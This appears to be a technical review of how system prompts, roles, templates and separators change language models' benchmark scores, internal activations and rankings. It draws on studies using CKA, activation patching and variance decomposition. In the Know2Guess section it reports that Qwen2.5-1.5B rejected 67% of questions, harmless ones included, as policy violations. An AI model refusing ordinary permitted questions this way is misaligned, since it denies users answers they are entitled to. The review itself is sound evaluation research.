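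For each model, Abrantes found a significant difference among the five prompts overall, but not between any two of them. The most likely source is the prompt that the model wrote for itself, since GPT-4o answered five fewer questions correctly with it, and Llama ten fewer, than when given only the question.

Five repeats gave 740 responses per model and prompt, but this is not equivalent to an exam with 740 questions. If a model gives the same answer every time, the repeats add nothing. If its answers vary, averaging them gives a better estimate of how it does on those 148 questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. For the average difference between two prompts, they combine as follows:

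variance = (1/N) × [ variance between questions + (variance between runs / K) ]

N is the number of questions and K is the number of runs. Repeating the same questions in more runs shrinks only the second term. The first term reflects the chance that another equally good set of questions would have favoured the other prompt. Researchers can ignore it if they only want to know how GPT-4o does on this particular exam, but not if they are making a claim about medical knowledge in general.

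Repeating each question can still be very useful. Wang found that variation between runs was usually the larger source of noise when comparing two models on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant when the analysis ignored that they had answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question and averaging repeated answers reduced this threshold to 2 to 4 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends doing both.

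The Portuguese study has the right data for such an analysis, but its published scores don't seem to use it. An average of five runs can end in a fraction, such as 128.4 correct answers, yet all ten averages are whole numbers. If every possible fraction were equally likely, this would happen by chance about one time in ten million. Perhaps the models scored the same every time, or the analysis reduced the five answers to each question to one before calculating accuracy. Either way, the table doesn't show how much the answers varied.

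Other exam studies use repeated runs in ways that can mislead. Hsieh and colleagues compared total scores from five runs, which tests whether a gain is larger than the variation between runs on the same exam. GPT-4's 3.2-point gain on the midterm was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but this doesn't mean it would appear on a different exam.

Zhang and colleagues treated their 900 responses per prompt as if each came from a different question. For o3, which nearly always repeated its answers, 900 responses contain little more information than 300, so this treatment makes a difference between prompts look more certain than it is. Their test also ignored that both prompts covered the same questions, which makes a difference look less certain than it is. The two errors may partly cancel out, but only an analysis of the answers to each question could show by how much.

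### Newer models or less room to improve

Hsieh and colleagues conclude that newer models need less help from prompts and score close to the maximum without it. These are separate explanations for why prompts raise newer models' scores less. A model that already scores 92% can gain at most eight points, so its score will rise less than a weaker model's even if the prompt helps both equally.

One way to allow for the newer models' smaller room for improvement is to calculate the share of missing marks that the prompt recovered. On the midterm, this share was 26% for GPT-3.5, 17% for GPT-4, 9% for GPT-4o, 2% for o1-mini and zero for o1. The benefit therefore shrank faster than the room for improvement, which suggests that the newer models responded less to the prompt. But GPT-4o's 9% represents a single mark, and the paper's figures are inconsistent. A second table shows o1-mini's final exam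 score rising from 81.57% to 84.71%, while the run-by-run scores show it rising from 91.4% to 91.6%. The second table's figures imply that the prompt recovered 17% of o1-mini's missing marks, the same share as for GPT-4 on the midterm.

A prompt's benefit is hard to detect on an exam where models already score very high. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored above 95% on Japan's national medical exam. A model that scores 95% on a 100-question exam has five wrong answers. Even if a prompt corrected all five and caused no new errors, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Harm is easier to detect, because many more answers could change from right to wrong. The steady scores of the newer models in Hsieh's study are therefore better evidence that the prompt did no harm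 than that it could not help.

Other exams leave more room for a prompt to raise scores. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination* reports scores from 79.2% to 93.3% for five recent models on two anaesthesiology exams. The ophthalmology questions were harder, and GPT-5 got about 31% of them wrong under either prompt. A shortage of errors therefore can't explain why the expert role didn't help. The same is true of the MedXpertQA result in *Scientific Agents*. Scores there were 2.2 points lower with a matched medical profile than with an assistant prompt, and a third of the answers given with the assistant prompt were wrong.

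In Hsieh's study, GPT-4 gained 3.2 points on the medical school midterm when the prompt added a role and asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the ophthalmology study, where both prompts asked for reasoning, GPT-4 scored two points lower with the prompt that included a role. The exams and marking also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the request for reasoning helped the older models and the role did not. Models such as o1 reason before answering without being asked, which would explain why the same prompt helped them little.

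On this reading, newer models have become less sensitive to being told to reason. These exam studies can't show whether they have also become less sensitive to roles, because none tested GPT-3.5 with a role alone. A better test would give an old and a new model the role and the request for reasoning separately, on exams hard enough that each model scores about 70% with neither.

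## Measurements inside the model

When a model gets the same exam score under two prompts, it may have processed the questions the same way both times, or the second prompt may have changed a great deal inside the model without changing the answers. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, but researchers can compare an open-weight model's internal calculations under the two prompts.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 and Qwen2.5-72B has 80. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the next layer takes these as its input.

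In a September 2026 experiment, researchers compared the activations of 17 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the same 100 queries under 20 system prompts, including an empty one and "You are a helpful assistant."

### Centered kernel alignment

To compare two prompts at one layer, the researchers used linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X be a table of activations under the empty prompt, with one row per query, and Y the same table under another prompt. After subtracting each column's average from its entries:

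CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA compares how the queries are arranged relative to one another under the two prompts. It is 1 when the arrangements are the same, apart from any rotation or overall change in size, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

If each activation were a single number, CKA would be the square of the ordinary correlation. Suppose three queries have activations of 1, 2 and 3 under the empty prompt. CKA is 1 if another prompt changes them to 11, 12 and 13, and 0 if it changes them to 3, 1 and 3.

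The researchers counted a layer as changed if its average CKA was below 0.95:

share of layers changed = layers with average CKA below 0.95 / all layers

The count leaves out the initial step that turns tokens into numbers. For Qwen2.5-72B, the share averaged 20.1% over all prompts, or about 16 of its 80 layers. The percentages depend heavily on the cutoff. For OLMo-2-7B, the model that changed most, the share rises from 54.5% at a cutoff of 0.90 to 68.8% at 0.95 and 81.8% at 0.99. The models rank in almost the same order at all three cutoffs.

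### The assistant prompt changed few layers

| Type of prompt | Example | Average share of layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety." | 7.3% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points." | 44.5% |
| Role | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |

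Besides the empty prompt, the minimal group contains the assistant prompt, "Respond to the user." and "You are an AI." The 4.9% is therefore not the value for the assistant prompt alone. If it is a plain average of these three prompts, the assistant prompt changed at most about 15% of layers, and that many only if the other two changed none.

The effect may be small because chat models already behave as assistants without being told to. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 characters and averaged the activations from each character's replies. These averages differed mainly along one axis, with figures such as ghosts and bards at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The models' default behaviour lay almost at the consultant end, so "You are a helpful assistant" may describe what the model is already doing. Lu and colleagues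 didn't test this explanation, because they pooled replies given without a system prompt with replies to prompts such as "Respond as yourself".

These results may also help explain why the domain prompts, which are expert prompts, changed only about half as many layers as the role prompts. Characters such as "lawyer" and "researcher" lie near the assistant end, and models typically played them while still describing themselves as an AI. The Shakespearean actor prompt is much further from a model's usual style and changed 61.2% of layers on average across the 14 smaller models.

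Some prompts in the role group also restrict the form of the answer, so the group doesn't isolate the effect of a role. The Shakespearean prompt asks for iambic pentameter, and the Python programmer prompt asks for only code. But the grumpy old man prompt has no such instruction and still changed 47.8% of layers, so the added instructions can't explain the whole effect.

### Changes that CKA misses

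A CKA value of 1 does not show that a layer's representation is unchanged, because a prompt can shift every query's activations by the same amount without affecting CKA, as in the example with 11, 12 and 13. A value of 1 is still commonly read as meaning no change, including in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), which uses CKA to compare models before and after further training.

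Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave models the same texts or images with different questions, such as what topic a story was about and what emotion it expressed. They then looked for the simplest transformation that would turn the activations under one question into those under the other. A uniform shift explained more of the change than any other kind of transformation. Applying only this shift at a single layer moved the model's output substantially towards an answer to the second question, and more complex transformations moved it closer still.

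These were task instructions, which require different answers, so their effects should be larger than those of an assistant prompt. But the results show that a CKA near 1 doesn't prove that a system prompt has no effect.

The September 2026 experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the type of system prompt from the difference between the activations with and without it. Across the 14 smaller models, the classifier was right 97.8% of the time on average, compared with 21% for guessing, and its accuracy was above 85% at every layer. Even the prompts that barely affected CKA therefore changed the activations detectably. A uniform shift in the activations would produce this pattern, since the classifier can detect such a shift and CKA can't.

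CKA also does not show what changed. The prompt "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." means the opposite of the safety prompts, but its CKA values rose and fell across the layers in almost the same way as theirs, with an average correlation of 0.997.

### Activation patching

Comparing activations shows where two runs differ, but some of those differences may have no effect on the output. Activation patching tests this by copying activations from one run into another:

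1. Run the model on a query with the system prompt and record the output.
2. Run it on the same query without the prompt and save the activations.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace the activations at chosen layers with the saved ones.
4. Measure how much the output changes.

The researchers patched the five layers that had changed most and, separately, the five that had changed least. If patching moves the output back towards what the model writes without the prompt, the patched layers carried some of the prompt's effect. The researchers used ten programming requests and measured the share of output lines that looked like code.

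Patching the most changed layers had a larger effect than patching the least changed layers in 16 of the 17 models. The exception was SmolLM2-1.7B, where so few layers had changed that the two sets hardly differed. In the three largest models, patching the most changed layers shifted the share of code lines by more than 0.42, while patching the least changed layers shifted it by less than 0.03. Some of this difference is expected, because replacing activations with nearly identical ones can't do much.

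### Different text, same answer

Models with a larger share of changed layers also produced more varied text across the 20 prompts. The researchers measured this with ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1 using the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order:

change in text = 1 − average ROUGE-L between replies under different prompts

Across the 17 models, the share of layers that changed and the variation in the text had a rank correlation of 0.761. OLMo-2-7B had the largest share of changed layers and the most varied text, with a variation score of 0.683. SmolLM2-1.7B changed in only 4.2% of its layers but had a variation score of 0.493. Six of the models are sizes of Qwen2.5 and probably behave alike, so the correlation is less certain than it would be with 17 unrelated models. Leaving out the format prompts, which change the text by design,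 reduced the correlation to 0.645.

Text overlap is a poor guide to correctness. "The answer is 3" and "The answer is 2" have a ROUGE-L of 0.75, although at most one is right. A plain sentence and a line of verse can both name vitamin C as the cure for scurvy while sharing few words. A large internal change may therefore alter the style of a reply without changing its accuracy.

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) used correct answers as the outcome instead. They tested two small Llama 3.2 models and Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU, comparing roles such as "Asian student" and "dull student" with the baseline "You are a helpful assistant." They began each reply with "The best answer is", so the model's next token was its choice of letter.

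For the smallest Llama model, the results with the assistant prompt and the "Asian student" role were:

| | "Asian student" right | "Asian student" wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant prompt right | 6,846 | 262 |
| Assistant prompt wrong | 227 | 6,707 |

The role changed whether the answer was correct on 489 questions, or 3.5%, but accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.12. With the "White student" role, 300 answers changed from right to wrong and 246 from wrong to right, which lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. The p-value for this role is about 0.02, which is weak evidence because the researchers compared ten pairs of roles.

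To find where in the model the role had its effect, Poonia and Jain took the questions that the model answered correctly in one role and incorrectly in another, and patched activations from the correct run into the incorrect one. In the smallest Llama model, the most influential parts were the early processing layers and the attention layers in the middle, which move information between tokens. The early layers built up information about the word that named the role, and the attention layers then used it to choose an answer. In the first layer, patching the activations for that word alone worked nearly as well as patching them for the whole prompt.

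The researchers also found that patching activations from the assistant run into the "Asian student" and "White student" runs improved the answers, and took this as a sign that the model's response to those roles hampers its reasoning. But they had selected only questions that the model answered correctly with the assistant prompt and incorrectly in the role, so patching could hardly make the answers worse. The same procedure would probably favour the "Asian student" role on the 227 questions where the model did better in that role.

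The near balance of gains and losses under the student roles is also some evidence against the claim that role prompts interfere with recall. A role that blocked access to facts should cause many more losses than gains. A long expert prompt might have a different effect, and none of these experiments tested the claim directly by tracing the recall of a particular fact with and without an expert prompt.

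### Does internal change predict lost accuracy?

The prompts changed a larger share of layers in the Llama model than in the two Qwen models, though the comparison between families is rough. Over all 20 prompts, the average share was 17.9% in Qwen2.5-7B, 20.1% in Qwen2.5-72B and 64.2% in Llama-3.1-70B. For role prompts alone, it was 33.0% in Qwen2.5-72B and 81.5% in Llama-3.1-70B. In the 162-role study, Zheng and colleagues found that the same two Qwen models were insensitive to every role, while more roles harmed Llama-3-70B than its smaller version.

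This match is suggestive, but it covers only a few models, and the two experiments used different versions of Llama. Mistral-7B doesn't fit the pattern well. It was among the models that changed deeply inside, but matched roles lowered its MMLU score by only 1.4 points in Hu and colleagues' experiment, compared with 2.7 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Chat templates may also contribute to the gap between families. If the software treated the empty system prompt as a missing one, Qwen2.5's template would have inserted its default assistant prompt into the baseline. The assistant prompt would then seem to change Qwen2.5 less than it really does.

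### A mathematical account of prompt sensitivity

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an account of how a difference in activations becomes a difference in answers. They treat the rest of the model, from a given layer onwards, as a smooth function. Its input is the activations h, and its output is the log probability of the correct answer token y. If two prompts with the same meaning produce activations h₀ and h₁, then:

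log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient at h₀, a list of how steeply the log probability rises or falls as each activation changes. The formula is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats a curved function as a straight line near one point. It leads to an upper limit on the approximate difference:

|g · (h₁ − h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If a model had only two activations and a gradient of (0.2, −0.1), a new prompt that changed the activations by (2, −1) would raise the log probability by 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, taking a probability of 40% to about 66%. A change of (1, 2) would raise it by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Both changes are the same size and have the same upper limit on their effect, 0.5, but the second has no effect on the answer. On this account, the size of an internal change limits its effect on accuracy but doesn't determine it.

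Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets, including MMLU. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between activations under two templates grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the upper limit from rising. Liu and Chu contrast this growing distance with an image classifier, which brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers.

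That contrast is uncertain. Liu and Chu scaled the image activations to a common length before measuring distances, but their formula for language models uses unscaled distances. Activations in language models usually grow from layer to layer, so some of the increase in distance may reflect their size. A distance of 70 may also be too large for a straight-line approximation to be accurate, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors.

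Within each model family, models with a higher average upper limit more often got the same question right under one template and wrong under another. This links the theory to correctness, although each family has only two or three models.

They also used a form of activation patching, overwriting one prompt's activations with the other's at a chosen layer. For Qwen1.5-4B on a set of science questions, the average gap in log probability without patching was 2.49, or a 12-fold difference in probability. Patching a quarter of the way through the model reduced the gap to 1.66, patching halfway through reduced it to 1.06, and patching three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, or about a twofold difference.

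This is good evidence that the wording affects the outputs through differences in activations. It is weaker evidence for the approximation, since almost any account would predict that matching the activations brings the outputs closer together. A more direct test would compare the gap the formula predicts for each pair of prompts with the measured gap.

Liu and Chu also found that the template explained more of the variation in the model's raw token scores than the question did, in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. This doesn't mean the template matters more for accuracy. A template that ends with "Answer:" can raise the scores of all four letters together without changing which one the model chooses.

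## How scoring and prompt variation affect scores and model rankings

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity in published scores comes from how evaluators mark the answers. They varied the prompts and marked the answers both with fixed rules and with a second language model. Scores that differed widely between prompts under the fixed rules often differed little when the second model did the marking.

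The experiment covered four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the six question sets were multiple choice: GPQA and two sets of science questions, ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA. The others were SimpleQA, MATH and NarrativeQA, which contains questions about long stories.

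Each question set had 12 prompt templates, fixed wordings with a slot for the question. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, in whether they labelled the options with letters or numbers, and in the answer format. One specified "I have chosen option [choice]", while another ended with "Response:". None of the multiple-choice templates assigned the model a role.

### Marking by rule and by judge

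For NarrativeQA, the rule counts the words a reply shares with the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", only one of the two words matches, so a correct answer gets half marks. A rule that required an exact match would give it zero. The judge reads the question, the reference and the reply, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing.

For the multiple-choice sets, the rule compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options. Under this rule, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25%, no better than guessing, to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the same model averaged 90% with a standard deviation of half a point, so its low scores under the rule evidently did not reflect a lack of knowledge.

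Hua and colleagues also checked whether the models kept the same order from one template to another, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1))

K is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's ranks under the two templates. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With four models, swapping two adjacent models gives 0.8. The table shows the average over all pairs of templates.

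| Question set | Rule | Judge, same models as the rule | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | Not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | No rule available | – | 0.81 |

On GPQA, the order of the four open-weight models was still unstable when the judge scored the answers, with a correlation of 0.50. Adding the three commercial models raised the correlation to 0.90, probably because those three score well above the small models under any template. A high correlation in a mixed group therefore doesn't mean an evaluator can rank similar models reliably.

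Rule-based scoring can be as stable as the judge, as it was on MATH. The rule there simplifies each expression and tests whether it is mathematically equivalent to the reference.

The multiple-choice comparison, however, changed the task as well as the marking, because the rule used option probabilities while the judge used a written reply. The same problem makes Hu and colleagues' result for expert prompts hard to interpret. NarrativeQA is a cleaner test because both methods marked written answers, and there the correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.87.

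A judge can also add variation. The standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's ARC-Challenge scores across templates was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own.

To check the judge, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each question set under all 12 templates, or 600 answers per set. The judge agreed closely with the students' majority verdict (kappa 0.92 overall). Agreement was weakest on NarrativeQA (0.67), but the students agreed with one another about as poorly there.

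The students' marks also show how often a template changed whether an answer was right. On SimpleQA, 88% of questions had the same result under all 12 templates. On GPQA, only 52% did, and Gemma-2 got the other 24 of the 50 questions right under some templates and wrong under others. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is fair for the average score, but it understates how often individual answers changed between right and wrong.

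### When a prompt changes willingness to answer

Better marking can't remove differences in whether a model tries to answer. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured these differences with a test of 1,080 questions, of which 867 have an answer and 213 should be declined. Some of the 213 ask about invented things, such as who received the "Valewick Medal", and others leave out information needed to answer. The main score, called reliability, is the share of all questions on which the model did the right thing.

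Llama-3-8B took the test with a standard prompt and a more compact one:

| | Standard prompt | Compact prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the 867 answerable questions | 359 (41.4%) | 325 (37.5%) |
| Correctly declined, of the 213 others | 24 (11.3%) | 155 (72.8%) |
| Reliability | 383 of 1,080 (35.5%) | 480 of 1,080 (44.4%) |

The compact prompt lost 34 correct answers and gained 131 correct refusals to guess. At these rates, it scores higher than the standard prompt only if more than about 6% of the questions are unanswerable. An ordinary knowledge test has no unanswerable questions, so it would show only the four-point loss.

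The prompts' wording about abstention is a more likely cause of the change than the role sentence, "You are a careful question-answering system", which opens the standard prompt and is absent from the compact one. The compact prompt opens by instructing the model to answer "or explicitly abstain", while the standard prompt instructs it to abstain "only" when the answer is unknown or can't be determined.

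A third prompt told the model to give its best guess and nothing else. Declining earned no credit under this format, so Llama's reliability of 28.2% works out to 305 correct answers, or 35.2% of the answerable questions. That is fewer than under the standard prompt, even though the model had been told to guess. The marking may be partly responsible, since it required a short answer that matched the reference almost exactly, and a full-sentence reply would fail.

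The prompt change affected the other two models in the comparison differently. Qwen2.5-3B's reliability changed by only 0.3 points between the standard and compact prompts. With the standard prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B rejected 67% of the questions, including harmless ones, as policy violations. It scored higher when the prompt didn't offer the option to reject questions on those grounds.

It is unclear how well these results carry over to real gaps in knowledge. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the wording of the questions, and it ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones 98% of the time. A model could therefore decline partly because a question sounds invented. This problem matters less for the comparison of prompts, which used the same questions throughout.

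### Splitting the variance

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reach a much less reassuring conclusion than Hua and colleagues. In *Brittlebench*, they made small changes to the prompts of six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, GPQA and TruthfulQA, and report that such changes can account for up to half of the variation in a model's results.

That figure comes from a variance decomposition. Let Y be 1 when the model answers a question correctly under a given prompt and 0 when it doesn't. The total variance of Y then splits into two parts:

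Var(Y) = variance between questions of [ average Y over prompts ] + average over questions of [ variance of Y over prompts ]

Variance between questions is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. If a model answers the same question correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under another, that adds to the variance within questions. Romanou and colleagues call the within-question share of the total variance the brittleness score.

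Take four questions and three prompts:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Average | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | | |

Half of the twelve results are correct, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The four question averages have a variance of 0.139, and the average variance within questions is 0.111. The brittleness score is therefore 0.111/0.25, or 44%. Every prompt scores 50%, so comparing the prompts' average scores would not show that changing the prompt changed the result on half of the questions.

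Readers can't use the score to distinguish this pattern from one in which a bad prompt lowers accuracy across all questions, because both add variance within questions. A low score is informative on its own, but readers need the accuracy of each prompt to interpret a high one.

In most of the open-weight models, about half of the variance was within questions. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the share was lower but still above 25%. Across models, the within-question share exceeded half on MMLU and GPQA, while question difficulty accounted for most of the variance on the other four tests.

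Romanou and colleagues suggest that MMLU and GPQA are close to saturated, so models now differ mainly in how well they handle surface changes. For GPQA, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation. If a model picks one of four options at random each time, the total variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, all of it within questions, and the brittleness score is 100%. A test that is too hard for a model can therefore make the model look extremely sensitive to prompts.

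Each model also answered each version of a question only once, so the method counts any variation between runs of the same prompt as prompt sensitivity. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat the within-question share as an upper limit on prompt sensitivity. The overestimate may be small for open-weight models that always choose their most probable next word, but Kassis's repeated runs of Gemini showed that it need not be small for other models.

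### What the small changes did to accuracy

*Brittlebench* has four groups of prompt changes. Word-level changes introduce typos, delete common words, or split and merge words. Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the text. Paraphrases reword the question. The last group adds context, including emotional phrases, explanatory paraphrases and personas. The personas make this group the most relevant to system prompts.

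The personas were not system prompts in the usual sense. The system message held a fixed instruction on how to give the answer, and the added context apparently went into the rest of the prompt. This table shows average accuracy on the six tests when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Model | Unchanged | Persona | Emotional phrase | Explanatory paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 77.68% | 78.05% | 77.08% |
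| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97% | 69.96% | 69.90% | 69.22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53% | 81.18% | 80.70% | 81.21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50% | 78.45% | 78.49% | 77.55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71% | 74.92% | 75.04% | 75.33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.41% | 65.37% | 65.04% | 64.53% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.67% | 59.36% | 62.56% | 66.81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.48% | 28.70% | 40.95% | 45.29% |

A persona lowered the scores of Claude, Llama-3.3-70B and the three Qwen3 models by about a point or less, which is close to the earlier findings on ordinary roles. The other three models lost more, and those losses need further examination.

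GPT-5 lost four points with a persona and 3.7 points when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation. All 12 changes outside the padding group lowered its score to 70.4% or less, while the three kinds of padding gave scores between 73.2% and 74.8%. The loss is therefore hardly specific to personas. A technical difference between batches of runs could also produce this pattern, and repeating the unchanged prompt would have helped rule that out.

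In Llama-3.1-8B, the persona lowered accuracy by almost 15 points, compared with 2.5 for an emotional phrase. When the prompt also contained worked examples, accuracy with the persona was 16.2%, and padding with quotation marks lowered it to 10.7%. Random guessing would score above 20% on these tests, which mostly have four or five options.

The answer format is a more likely cause than lost knowledge, as with this model's below-chance score in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Romanou and colleagues told the models to put the letter inside a special tag and scored only the tag's contents, so a correct letter anywhere else counted as wrong. A judge might have marked many of those answers correct.

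Step-by-step reasoning made little difference to Claude's sensitivity to wording changes. Three kinds of word-level change lowered its accuracy by 2.38 points with reasoning and 2.79 points without it. This comparison excluded questions where the program failed to extract an answer.

### The worst variant is not the typical one

Each headline "drop" in *Brittlebench* is the gap in score between the unchanged prompt and the worst-scoring variant in a group of changes. The drop of about 21% that Romanou and colleagues report in their abstract is the effect of quotation marks on Llama-3.1-8B.

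Claude's result for padding shows how far the worst case can be from the average. Quotation marks lowered its accuracy by 1.87 points, but spaces raised it by 1.46 and line breaks by 1.00. The reported drop is the worst case, although the three kinds of padding raised accuracy by 0.2 points on average.

This measure is useful for estimating how badly a careless format could hurt a model, but less useful for estimating the effect of an ordinary prompt change. Taking the worst of several variants also exaggerates the effect of chance, as it did for names and colours in *Principled Personas*.

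Some of the changes are also harsher than anything a careful evaluator would introduce. The default typo setting, for example, gave each word a 50% chance of being altered. Even so, GPT-5, acting as a judge, found that only 5 of 2,400 sampled questions had lost information needed to answer them.

### How often the ranking of models changed

A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This comparison did not include Claude or GPT-5. The figure counts any change of order, including a swap between two models a fraction of a point apart, so it does not measure how much the rankings change.

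The rank correlations are a better measure of how much the rankings changed. With six models, swapping two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94. Adding a persona to prompts without worked examples gave an average of 0.82, about the same as swapping first with second, third with fourth, and fifth with sixth. Line breaks around the text had the largest effect, at 0.63, and spaces around punctuation the smallest, at 0.91. Rankings were mostly steadier when the prompt contained worked examples, and the average for personas rose to 0.90.

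Choosing other questions of the same difficulty would also reorder models that are nearly tied. Part of the 63% may therefore reflect close scores rather than the effect of the prompt, but how much is unclear without a measure of how often such reordering happens.

### Thirty ways to separate two examples

Changing a single character in a prompt can change a model's score dramatically. Many tests show the model a few solved examples, with a separator between them, before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators, including a line break, a comma, "#" and "&", and changed nothing else.

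| Model | Lowest MMLU score | Highest MMLU score | Spread on MMLU | Spread on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 52.0% | 18.3 points | 5.8 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% | 60.2% | 29.4 points | 10.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% | 80.2% | 16.1 points | 2.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 78.6% | 45.6 points | Not tested |

Qwen2.5-7B had a reported spread of 23.5 points on MMLU but only 1.8 on ARC-Challenge. The larger Llama model was about as sensitive as the smaller one on MMLU and more sensitive on a set of everyday reasoning questions, where its scores ranged over 40 points.

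Su and colleagues write that changing the separator can put any model in the lead. Their full MMLU results support this only if the models can use different separators. When the three small models use the same separator, Qwen2.5-7B leads with 25 of the 30 separators and Gemma-2-9B with the other five. Llama-3.1-8B can lead only if it gets a separator that suits it while the other two get ones that don't suit them.

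That is still a practical concern because laboratories often publish scores from their own set-ups, but it is a different problem from unstable rankings under a shared protocol.

The spread in GPT-4o's scores may overstate how much the separator affects the model's accuracy, because the scores also depend on how its answers were extracted. For the open-weight models, Su and colleagues could use the probabilities of the answer options. OpenAI's interface did not provide these, so they extracted GPT-4o's answers from its written replies, using their own search pattern after the standard one failed. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over all the separators, but scored 33.0% with a question mark and 48.9% with a colon. Those separators may have led the model to give more wrong answers or to phrase its answers in a way that the pattern missed. Having a judge mark the same replies would help show which happened.

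The set-up also seems to have suited some models poorly, regardless of the separator. Llama-3.1-8B scored at most 52.0% on MMLU, whereas Hu and colleagues measured a baseline of 68.4% for the same model.

The separator probably affects how models read the prompt. In a task where the model had to look up an entry among the examples, a line break raised Llama-3.1-8B's attention to the right entry by 25% compared with a space. Adding a line that told the models which character separated the examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU average from 49.7% to 63.9%, and Llama-3.1-70B's average on the everyday reasoning questions from 52.2% to 77.8%. That line can't have taught either model any facts, so much of the original loss must have come from the models misreading the prompt or from how their output was scored.

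### Choosing the best of twenty prompts

The studies so far examine whether a prompt changes the ranking of models, but a developer who tries several system prompts on one model needs the ranking of the prompts to be stable. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this stability with 20 prompts for MMLU and 20 for the mathematics set GSM8K. The prompts differed in their instructions, reasoning cues and restrictions on the output.

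Three small open-weight models answered five random samples of each question set. The samples had 50, 100 or 200 questions, and each model answered the same questions under all 20 prompts within a sample. The models always gave their most probable response, so for a given model and prompt, only the choice of questions varied.

| Model, on MMLU | Rank correlation, 50 questions | Rank correlation, 200 questions | Different winners in five samples of 200 |
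|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.60 | 5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.48 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.86 | 4 |

With samples of 200 questions, the overall ranking of prompts was fairly stable in two of the models, but the top prompt kept changing. In Mistral-7B, a different prompt scored highest in every sample. Du and colleagues found that the bad prompts stayed near the bottom, while prompts with similar averages switched ranks at the top.

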